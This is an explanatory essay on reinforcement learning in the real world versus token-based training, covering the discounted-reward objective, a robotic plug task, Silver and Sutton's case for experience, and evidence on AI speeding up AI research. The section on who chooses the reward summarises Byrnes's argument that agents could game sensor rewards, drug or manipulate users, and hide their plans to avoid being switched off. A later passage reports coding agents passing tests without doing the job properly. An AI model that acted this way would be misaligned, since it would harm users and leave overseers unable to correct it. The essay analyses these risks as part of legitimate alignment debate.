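# Reinforcement learning agents trained in the real world: how soon, what slows them, and whether language models can do without them

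## What training by interaction with the real world means

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains machines by trial and error. The program that makes the decisions is called the agent. It acts, something scores the result, and a training algorithm changes the agent to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of RL takes place in games and simulators, where failure has almost no consequences. In real-world RL, the agent acts and gets its results in the physical world or among real people. For example, a robot arm practises on a real socket, or a program learns from what real customers accept.

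Researchers disagree about how much the next capable AI agents will need training by interaction with the real world. Some expect those agents to learn mainly by acting in the world and correcting their behavior based on what happens. Others expect that such practice will be unnecessary for a long time for systems that work on tokens, the small units into which software divides text, images and movements. A third group thinks simulators can supply most of the practice. The terms these researchers share, especially "closed loop" and "practical", have more than one meaning.

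### The loop and its objective

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, divides every RL problem into an agent and an environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. One step later it receives the next observation and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. Before the agent can try again, someone or something has to return the environment to a starting state, which is called a reset.

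An RL agent has to find out which actions lead to reward by trying them, because nobody tells it which action was right. In their *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto use this to distinguish RL from learning on labelled examples, where a supervisor supplies the correct answer for each case.

Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns to the environment everything that the agent cannot change at will, including the calculation of the reward and even a robot's own motors, linkages and sensors. A worn gear is therefore part of the world the robot has to learn about.

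The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, not just at the next step. For a task with episodes, the usual objective is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹R_T ]

Here π is the policy and J(π) is its overall score. Training searches for a policy with a high score. R₁ is the reward that follows the first action, R₂ the reward that follows the second, and so on up to R_T, where T is the last step of the episode. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and when γ is close to 1, distant rewards count almost in full. E is the expected value, the average over all the ways an episode can turn out when the agent follows π. Episodes can turn out differently because the policy and the world may each behave differently from one time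 to the next.

The discount is optional when episodes end. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, leaves it out and adds up the rewards.

### A worked example: inserting a plug

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a robot arm to insert a plug into a socket, starting with the plug about 15 centimetres from its final position. The observation consists of images from two cameras on the wrist, plus the gripper's position, velocity and state and the forces acting on it. The action is a shift of about a centimetre at most and a slight rotation. A person marks each episode as a success or a failure, so the reward is 1 if the plug ends up fully inserted and 0 otherwise. An episode ends on success or after 300 steps.

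Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.97. Only one step can earn a reward, so the sum has a single nonzero term, and success at step n is worth 0.97ⁿ⁻¹. The human demonstration they recorded took 99 steps, which makes it worth 0.97⁹⁸, or about 0.05. The trained policy got the plug in after 54 steps, worth 0.97⁵³, or about 0.20. Without the discount, both would be worth 1, and the objective would not favour the faster one.

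The same arithmetic can favor an unreliable policy over a reliable one. A policy that fails half the time but needs only 54 steps when it succeeds has an expected score of about 0.10, twice that of a policy that succeeds every time in 99 steps. A factory manager would choose the slower policy. Engineers have to choose the reward and the discount carefully, because even in a task this simple, the policy with the highest score may not be the one the robot's owner wants.

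The arm receives a reward only at the end of an episode, so the software has to work out how much credit the earlier movements towards the socket deserve. It stores each step (what the arm observed, what it did, what followed) and uses the stored steps in groups of 256 to update its networks. One of these networks, the critic, estimates the discounted reward still to come after a given action. The final push is worth 1, the move before it 0.97, and the one before that 0.94. Over many updates, the critic's estimates account for the reward at earlier and earlier steps, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Liu and colleagues describe phases of training in which a faulty critic keeps sending the arm away from its target.

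An arm that moved at random would hardly ever hit the socket, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore use the demonstration to guide the arm. When the gripper strays more than two centimetres from the relevant stretch of the recorded path, the software generally steers it back. The software stops making these corrections once the policy completes an episode with fewer than ten of them.

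What an agent learns depends on what counts as success. *Event2Reward* (2026) includes a similar plug task with a limit of 190 steps, in which a human operator checks that the plug is fully seated. In its task of pressing a memory module into a slot, full seating also counts as success, even if the retaining clips don't engage. Someone assembling a computer might well want the clips closed, but this reward doesn't train an agent to close them.

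### Four kinds of training that are easy to confuse

An engineer could teach the arm to insert the plug in at least four ways, and only two of them are real-world RL.

The simplest method is to copy recordings, which researchers call imitation learning or behaviour cloning. A person performs the insertion many times, and the network learns to predict the person's action from the sensor readings. It receives no reward and tries nothing out. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026) applies this to connectors of the sort found in car doors, using a camera and a force sensor. The method's known weakness is drift. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026), a paper about modelling brains and behaviour, explains that the network's own actions lead it into states that the recordings hardly cover. For example, a plug that sits slightly crooked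 after one poor move may not resemble anything in the recordings, which makes the next move more likely to be poor as well.

The engineer can instead use RL in a simulator or software sandbox, where the arm, the socket and the contact between them are all computer models. *WireCraft* (2026) is a simulated benchmark for cables and connectors. Some of its agents receive only images, while others receive the exact state of the simulated scene, which no camera on a real robot could deliver. Nobody has to reset the scene by hand. The policy learns from its own successes and failures, but under the simulator's physics, and a real socket may respond differently.

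RL on batches of real episodes moves the trial and error onto the physical machine. Amin and colleagues run their robot on a task, label each episode by its outcome, and sometimes have a person take over to correct a mistake. Between rounds of collection, they train a network to estimate how well an episode is going and use its estimates to retrain the policy. Liu and colleagues use a shorter cycle, updating their arm's policy while it practises, but their work belongs here too because practice is a separate phase and the policy they test has stopped changing. Each episode also needs a physical reset. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), which deals with industrial connectors that have tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres, a scripted movement returns the arm to the start after every attempt.

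In continual learning, training goes on for as long as the agent is in use. The arm would keep improving on the production line, from the plugs it inserts there. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, contrast this with what they call "train-then-fix", where developers freeze a policy at deployment and retrain it only when its performance has slipped. They adopt a definition based on the problem rather than the algorithm, under which a problem calls for continual RL if "the best agents never stop learning". A solved game such as checkers does not qualify, but a warehouse where the stock, the lighting and the wear on the gripper keep changing probably does.

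Developers mix these methods. Amin and colleagues, for example, start with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then add practice on real robots. So it makes more sense to ask which kind of training produced a given skill than to assign a whole system to one kind.

A coding agent first learns by imitation, predicting code that people wrote. Its developers then typically let it write programs in a sandbox and reward it when the tests pass. This is an unusual kind of simulation because the programs really run, so for the code itself there is no gap between training and reality. But the sandbox has no colleagues who change their minds, no customers and no live system that someone else has partly repaired. Under the definition above, this is not real-world RL. Coding tools can also be trained through real-world RL, however. Cursor Tab, an editor feature that suggests a programmer's next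 change, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Behdin and colleagues use it as an example of continual RL because its makers update the model on how programmers respond. One round of deployment, data collection and retraining takes an hour and a half to two hours. The rounds are short because the algorithm needs data from the current version of the policy, so responses to last week's version are of little help.

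A chatbot that its maker updates on user ratings could be learning in batches or continually, depending on how the updates are made. If the company collects ratings for three months and uses them to train the next release, it is doing RL on batches of real episodes. If it routinely updates the running model with new ratings every few hours, it is doing continual learning. Both count as real-world RL, even though no robot is involved, because the outcomes occur among real people. A chatbot that only picks up a user's preferences during a conversation is instead doing in-context learning, in which the model adapts to the text in front of it without changing its weights.

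### Two senses of "closed loop"

In closed-loop training, the agent's own actions produce the data it next learns from. RL in a simulator and RL on a real robot arm are both closed-loop, but training an agent to copy a fixed set of recordings is not.

Control engineers used the phrase long before. In their textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray call a system closed-loop when two parts influence each other in a cycle. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. It responds to each measurement but doesn't learn, because the rule it follows never changes.

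A robot can be closed-loop in how it acts but not in how it learns, or the reverse. *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking* (2025) studies policies that learn only from demonstrations. At run time, such a policy can plan 16 movements and carry out eight before it checks its sensors again, which is open-loop control for about a quarter of a second, or it can replan after every movement, which is closed-loop control. It learns nothing from the outcome in either case. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025), an agent learned closed-loop, through physical trials, to change the drag in a fluid flow. The researchers then replayed its recorded actions open-loop, with no feedback, and got similar average results under matched and stabilised conditions. A company that advertises "closed-loop" robots may therefore mean only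 that they respond to their sensors.

### What "token-based" covers

A token-based system reads and writes sequences of tokens, and its training consists mainly of recorded data and RL in software environments. Large language models are the main case, but tokens can also represent things other than text, such as movement. An engineer can divide the range of each robot joint into small intervals and assign each interval its own token. *M2Tok* (2026) describes a more elaborate code and puts the instruction, the camera images, the robot's state and the movements of both arms into one sequence. The model then predicts the next piece of movement as it would predict the next word. *Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model* (2026) adds movement tokens to the vocabulary of an existing vision-language model and represents one stretch of humanoid movement with 208 tokens: 100 for the end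 effectors, 62 for the body, 32 for the hands and 14 for kinematics.

Vision-language-action models take images and an instruction and output robot movements. According to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), early ones wrote these movements as tokens, while more recent ones attach a separate component that generates continuous motion from the language model's features. These hybrids are token-based in most of their parts and training data, but not in their final output.

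RL can be used to train a language model. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward might be a passed test. A model built on a language model can also practise in the real world. Amin and colleagues used RL on real laundry and real cardboard boxes to train a hybrid with a pretrained vision-language model at its core. Since language models and RL can be combined, the disagreement is about where the experience comes from. Once a model of this sort has practised in people's homes, its skill at folding shirts does not show that recorded data would have been enough.

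### Three thresholds of "practical"

A forecast of practical robots by a certain year could mean several things. Three thresholds cover most of them.

- Threshold A: the system is reliable at one prepared task. The arm inserts this plug into this socket on this bench, shift after shift, at a failure rate the owner can accept.
- Threshold B: the system learns new tasks in unfamiliar places with little human help. Someone wheels the arm into a strange workshop, hands it a connector it has never handled, and soon leaves it to get on with the job.
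- Threshold C: the system does a broad range of work at a cost competitive with people. The arm, or whatever has replaced it, does most of what an assembly worker does in a day, and the total bill, including supervision and repairs, is no higher than that of employing the worker.

"Little human help" in B has to include every kind of help. Liu and colleagues' arm needs only one demonstration, but a person also labels the outcomes and marks two recovery points on the recorded path before training starts.

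B and C could each be reached without the other. A manufacturer could in principle reach C with a machine that was trained on every task in advance and learns nothing new on site. A robot could also learn quickly in unfamiliar places and still cost too much to hire.

These thresholds also differ from the scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025), which grades published work by where researchers have validated a method: only in simulation (Level 0), in limited or diverse laboratory conditions (1 and 2), in confined or diverse real-world conditions (3 and 4), or in a commercial product (5). The scale excludes task complexity by design, so a product that does one simple thing well can be at Level 5 but no further than threshold A.

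The dispute over real-world RL comes down to three questions, and the answers may differ for A, B and C. The first is how soon training in the real world will get systems past each threshold. The second is whether that training is slowed by the number of episodes a robot needs, the need for people to stand beside it, or something else. The third is whether developers can avoid real-world training by using either recorded data and software environments or simulators. They might avoid most of it by training a policy almost entirely elsewhere and using real episodes only to remove its last few errors.

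## The case that real experience is necessary and close

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known argument that AI needs experience of its own. David Silver led the development of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that learned to play board games at a superhuman level, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard RL textbook. They define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They expect agents that learn mostly from such data to surpass people in many fields, and they call the transition "imminent". Their essay is a position paper and reports no new experiments.

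### From human data to experience

Language models get most of their abilities by imitating what people have written. Silver and Sutton think this is enough for competence at many things but probably not for surpassing people. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. Existing data also can't include theorems that nobody has thought of. They also say progress from supervised learning alone is slowing, though they give no figures.

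Experience is different because a better agent reaches situations that a weaker one never sees, and so has more to learn from. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that software can check. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with the proof checker. They argue that a fixed method of producing synthetic data wouldn't have the same effect, because a strong agent soon outgrows it.

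The agents they describe differ from a chatbot in four ways. One is that each agent has a long stream of experience instead of a series of short conversations. A health assistant linked to someone's wearable devices could follow their sleep and activity for months and change its advice as trends emerged. It could also recommend something unpleasant now that would benefit them later.

Their actions and observations also go beyond dialogue. They use a computer as a person would, run code, or control a telescope or a laboratory's robot arm.

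The agents' rewards are "grounded", meaning they measure what an action led to. An expert who rates a cake recipe just by reading it is making what Silver and Sutton call a prejudgement, which limits the agent to recipes the expert can appreciate. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward is grounded, even though it comes from a person.

Finally, they plan by predicting what their actions will do to the world, and correct the predictions when they turn out wrong. An agent that only imitated human reasoning would inherit human errors. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got past such ideas by running experiments, and the essay argues that agents will have to do the same.

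### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that an agent should keep learning even after it is good at its job. Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, which they explain in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents, and two equally complex systems can't hold complete models of each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on severe approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so it has to learn again when it moves or the world changes.

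A courier who can remember only 100 of a city's 10,000 streets does best by learning the district on this week's route and replacing that knowledge when the route changes. Permanently memorising the city's 100 busiest streets would work less well, however carefully someone had picked them.

Two papers have made the idea more exact. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) models an agent with fixed capacity that must keep its average error as low as possible over an unlimited future. In a suitably big world, the best such agent never stops learning, and extra capacity never brings diminishing returns. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) drops the imposed limit and makes the agent part of the environment, which constrains it whatever its capacity. If this describes real agents accurately, a larger model still needs to adapt.

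Sutton and Javed conclude that synthetic data is "a big mistake". In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To produce synthetic data for it, a company would need experts who already understood the problem, whereas the drone could gather its own data by flying. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies successfully train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers must have repeatedly fixed the simulator where it differed from the road. If so, people were learning from the real world for the car, and Javed would rather the car did this itself. He does want agents to practise in simulators, but ones they have learned themselves and can correct.

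### The argument, premise by premise

The essay and the hypothesis together make an argument with five steps:

1. Imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know.
2. To go further, an agent needs data from its own interaction with something.
3. No simulator comes close to the real world, so much of that interaction has to be real.
4. The world is bigger than any agent, so the learning can never stop.
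5. The methods this requires exist already or soon will.

Premise 1 is plausible for models trained only by imitation, and Silver and Sutton limit it to "many important topics and tasks". But the leading language models no longer rely on imitation alone. For example, some developers also reward coding agents for passing tests.

Premise 2 follows only in a weak form. The agent needs feedback that doesn't depend on what people already believe, but the rules of a game, a proof checker or software tests can supply that. RL on such checkable digital tasks is interaction, but it isn't real-world RL. Silver and Sutton even count some simulated feedback as grounded: one of their examples of a grounded reward is the strength of a new material as measured in a materials simulator. So a reader could accept everything they say about the limits of human data without concluding that agents must be trained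 in the physical world.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which has the least evidence. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to start from. AlphaProof practised against a proof checker and got past its human starting point. Both worked in settings where the rules were exact, success was unambiguous and attempts were easy to repeat. A robot arm making one attempt a minute would need about 190 years to make a hundred million. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents of this type "did not leap the gap" from simulators to open-ended problems whose rewards are hard to define. They hope that agents combining RL with the breadth of language models will.

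Sutton has since made the same distinction. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says agents succeed in games and mathematics because the programmer knows what each move does. He thinks the field has yet to produce an agent that learns how its world works and then plans with that knowledge. That is too strong, because the 2025 essay cites a program that learned its own model of Atari games, Go, chess and shogi and planned with it. Javed's narrower claim, that no agent has done this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend. Either way, AlphaZero and AlphaProof are good evidence for premise 2 but provide little evidence about premise 3.

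The direct argument for premise 3 is that simulators get things wrong. Sutton's examples are the friction and wear in a robot's motors, and other people's minds. But an inaccurate simulator may still be good enough. To train a robot arm to insert plugs, a simulator has to get the contact between plug and socket roughly right and can ignore nearly everything else. I find the point about minds harder to answer, because nobody can write a program that reliably predicts how a particular investor will respond to a pitch. A convincing test would train two copies of an agent on the same budget, one in the best available simulator and one in the real world, and compare them on the real task. Neither the essay nor the interview reports such a test.

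Premise 4 depends on how quickly an agent's knowledge goes out of date, which the size of the world doesn't determine. An arm that works at one prepared bench (threshold A) meets a tiny part of the world that may hardly change for years, so a frozen policy could be enough. A robot that moves between unfamiliar workshops (threshold B) is much more like the courier, but retraining it every month might still be enough. Endless learning also doesn't have to happen in the real world. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* presents an artificial environment meant to have the properties that keep an agent learning.

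It's also unclear what counts as learning. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton accept in-context adaptation as one way for an RL agent to learn. A year later, Sutton's main complaint about language models is that "their weights never change". Javed supports him with the case of people who lose proprioception, the sense of how one's body is positioned. They can't walk at first, but learn to over two or three years by watching their feet. This is good evidence that brains can relearn a very basic skill, but it doesn't show whether an assistant has to change its weights to learn a customer's habits when it could keep notes.

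### Language as a channel for experience

An agent doesn't need a body to have experience in this sense. Sutton says in the interview that a learner "could live entirely on the internet", for example by routing data or by working as an assistant that gradually learns what its user wants. An agent can also find out about real consequences through text. Someone who tells a chatbot that the cake came out dry, or that the headache is still there, gives it information that wasn't in any training set. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, even though people are part of that experience.

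A system that works on tokens can still learn from the world, depending on when feedback comes and what the developer does with it. A thumbs-up for a cake recipe is a grounded reward if the user gives it after eating the cake, but a prejudgement if the user gives it as soon as the recipe appears. Either way, it changes the model's weights only if the developer trains on it.

Language conveys some skills poorly, though. Sutton observes that nobody tells a child how to twitch its muscles. A teacher can say that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil must discover which movements of the tongue and lips produce the word. Javed adds that copying someone else's movements exactly would produce a different sound, because the pupil's mouth is different. Copied movements would presumably also give different results on a gripper with its own wear and slack. This is a stronger argument for physical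 practice than the general claim that human data is running out, but it covers only motor skills.

### What the two founders are building

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported. Their first goal is what they call continual deep learning. Updating a large network on a single new example tends to damage what it has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Cursor avoids this by updating its Tab feature on large batches of data from many users. Javed objects that all users then get the same updated version, while he might want to teach his own copy something specific.

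They propose two remedies in the Sequoia Capital interview. The first is to give each weight in the network its own step size, which sets how far one update can move it, and have the system learn these step sizes. Most weights would then barely move when a new example arrived. The second is to keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the randomness it starts with. Javed thinks a company couldn't add these methods to a finished language model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

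Oak Lab's longer-term plan resembles the design in Sutton's talk *The Oak Architecture*. In that design, the agent picks out a feature of its experience, sets itself the goal of bringing it about, learns how to do so, learns to predict the result, and then uses what it has learned as a single step in planning. A robot might notice that doors can be open, practise opening them, and then treat "open the door" as one step in a longer plan.

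The founders hope to have a much better form of continual deep learning "in the next couple years", which means around 2028. They also want to run a trillion-parameter mind on 20 watts, and Javed thinks this could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton calculates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would reach the target. At the same rate, efficiency would improve tenfold in five years, so the system would have to run on 200 watts today. Javed believes the right algorithm could already run on less than 2,000 watts. Neither date is a forecast of when a robot will pass any of the three thresholds.

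In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton wrote that existing technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", was a strong enough foundation. But when Sutton launched Oak Lab, he called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The two statements may be consistent if the algorithms were always the hard part. Even so, if premise 5 requires ideas nobody has yet made work at scale, "imminent" was too strong a word.

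Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026) that the company intends to reach superintelligence through RL. Three of the six new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which mastered the video game StarCraft II. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Ineffable's investors Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns everything, including motor skills, "in a world built to teach it", without pre-training or imitation.

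That sounds like a simulator. The company has also advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*. The article found no papers, demonstrations or timeline from the company. Its median forecast for a first public result is November 2027, and it gives a 51% chance that the first headline result will come from games or simulated environments, and 2% that it will come from robotics. This is one forecaster's judgement about a secretive company. Still, if the investors' description is right, Silver is starting with the kind of human-built world that Sutton considers far too small. Silver and Sutton agree about the limits of human data, but they seem to be acting on different answers to premise 3.

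### Who chooses the reward

An agent that learns from measured outcomes needs someone to decide which outcomes count. Silver and Sutton propose a reward with two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises some combination of measured signals, such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. At the upper level, feedback from the user adjusts the combination. They suggest a neural network for this, but a weighted sum shows the idea:

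r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here r is the reward, each s is a measured signal, and each w is its weight. The agent looks for the behaviour that maximises r, and the upper level looks for weights that lead to behaviour the user likes.

Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the agent's reward starts as one point per hour of sleep plus one per thousand steps. A day with 8 hours of sleep and 6,000 steps scores 14, while a day with 5 hours and 15,000 steps scores 20, so the agent recommends walking more and sleeping less. When the user complains of exhaustion, the upper level raises the weight on sleep to four. The first day then scores 38 and the second 35, and the agent changes its advice. The scheme is attractive because a few complaints can redirect a great deal of automatic learning.

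Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give RL agents safe motives, agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of agents like these. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the reward scheme would make them dangerous. The agent maximises what the sensors record, so it could strap the step counter to a paint shaker. In the example above, 60,000 shaken steps and a good night's sleep would score 92. If the user finds out and the upper level drops steps from the reward, the agent can raise recorded sleep by drugging the user. Making the user's satisfaction part of the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into expressing it. Byrnes calls the set of possible weightings a "snake pit" because a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help if they are all bad.

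Byrnes accepts that developers can notice a problem like the paint shaker and fix it today, and that this will keep working for a while. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if necessary and change the reward. He expects this method to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee being switched off, because it will then treat its developers as an obstacle and hide what it intends. Years of successful fixes would therefore be no evidence that the next one will succeed.

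Byrnes also thinks today's language models are fairly well behaved largely because they imitate people, most of whom care about others. An agent that learns only from consequences wouldn't pick up good behavior this way. If he's right, the objection is strongest against a plan like Ineffable's, which leaves out imitation altogether.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward gaming before they can build very capable agents, in which case the tools for alignment would exist by the time agents became dangerous. Byrnes expects companies to patch the cheating of current models without any new ideas, which wouldn't rule out a later failure. He concedes that an agent that never stops learning rarely stays in unfamiliar situations for long, because it trains on each surprise. The exceptions are actions that can't be undone and situations that the agent deliberately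 avoids.

Silver and Sutton claim that learning from experience has some safety advantages. An agent that keeps adapting can work around broken hardware, and can notice that people are distressed and change course. Users can also adjust its reward, correcting a bad goal step by step before it does much harm. Silver and Sutton say there's "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and admit that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. I think Byrnes has shown that the two-level reward is at best a sketch of a research problem. His prediction of sudden, irreversible failure is less well supported, because it concerns agents that plan far better than any RL system he could examine. Even so, the claimed advantage assumes that mistakes will be visible and reversible while they are small, and Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect this of an agent that has learned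 to anticipate correction.

Their remaining safety argument is that the physical world is slow. Even with AI-assisted design, a new drug needs trials that nobody can finish overnight, and this may act as "a natural brake" on AI that improves itself. But it wouldn't slow an agent that can learn in simulated worlds, and a company with a thousand robots could collect a thousand days of physical practice in one day. Any delay that physical learning does cause also counts against the claim that superhuman agents of this kind are close.

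## The case that token-based systems can do without it for a long time

The slowness of the physical world only matters to agents that have to learn there. The case that token-based systems can do without such learning for a long time has four premises:

1. Much valuable work consists of reading and writing tokens.
2. Software can often check the results, so a model can practise the work without leaving the computer.
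3. What the model learns there transfers to work that software can't check, or the model can pick up the rest from its input and from written notes.
4. AI research is work of this kind too, so automating it would speed up everything else, including robotics.

Even sceptics can accept the first premise. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, put the combined wages of knowledge workers at tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue was then about four orders of magnitude smaller, and took the gap as a sign of how much the models still couldn't do. Revenue is only a rough guide to ability, since competition can make valuable work cheap. But Patel is right that a model can't necessarily do a job just because the job consists of tokens.

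### RL with checkable rewards

The second premise depends on a particular kind of RL, in which a program decides whether the model succeeded. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers are in order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The developer supplies this description and some tests. For example, the list 9, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 4, 1, 3, 2 should give 2.5. Training then repeats four steps:

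1. The model writes several programs, say eight. It draws each token at random from the probabilities it currently assigns, so the programs differ.
2. The software runs each program in a sandbox. A program that takes the middle item without sorting returns 1 for the first list and fails. One that sorts but always takes a single item returns 3 for the second list, and fails too. Suppose two programs pass every test. They get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.
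3. The software subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.25, from each program's reward. The result is called the advantage: +0.75 for the two that passed and −0.25 for the six that failed.
4. The training algorithm changes the model's weights to make the programs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

In symbols, the last step moves the weights in the direction that increases

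L = A₁ log π(y₁|x) + A₂ log π(y₂|x) + … + A₈ log π(y₈|x)

Here x is the task description, each y is one of the programs, each A is that program's advantage, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y given x. Developers usually limit how much one update can change the model. Every token in a program has the same advantage, whether or not it helped the program pass, so a pointless comment in a passing program also becomes more likely. This tends to average out over many tasks, because pointless comments also appear in programs that fail.

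If all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The model has to succeed occasionally before RL can help it, which is one reason developers start with a model that has already learned from human code. Liu and colleagues solved the same problem for their robot arm with a demonstration. But a coding episode can take seconds, a reset means starting a fresh sandbox, and a data centre can run thousands of episodes at once.

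The reward is only as good as the tests. If every test used a list that was already in order, a function that never sorted anything could still pass. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar problem when it ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the tests, but it very rarely passed manual review.

Mathematics leaves less room for this, because a proof checker such as Lean rejects arguments that merely look convincing. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant.

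In October 2026 OpenAI published results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents one of them, a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn around. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

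Silver and Sutton pointed out that existing data can't include theorems nobody has thought of. Here a token-based system found one without any experience of the physical world. We can't tell from the proof how much RL with checkable rewards contributed, since the models also learned from human mathematics and can reason at length before they answer. Like AlphaProof's results, the proof is strong evidence about fields with exact rules but weak evidence about others.

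### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The fourth premise could make up for weaknesses in the others. If models can do AI research, they might find training methods that need less data, or better ways to train robots. Evidence about three leading companies came out in October and November 2026, and it is mixed.

The evidence for a speed-up is clearest at Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes from an index that combines results on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence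 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The scores of public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts this but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

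A separate estimate is based on the amount of code merged at Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If agents write long-winded code, the gain would look larger than it is. Other METR staff disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

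OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents finish, unaided, the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models for users.

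Staff presumably give agents tasks they think the agents might manage, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length could be lower. But people who come to trust agents tend to give them harder work, which would make the rise since March more impressive. The low score on inference code counts against the second premise. Software can check much of that work, for instance by measuring whether the new code is faster and gives the same output, so a good check evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will soon learn the task.

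Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). By October, AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One Gemini 4 model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

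A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu was counting any help that AI gives engineers. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on measurements.

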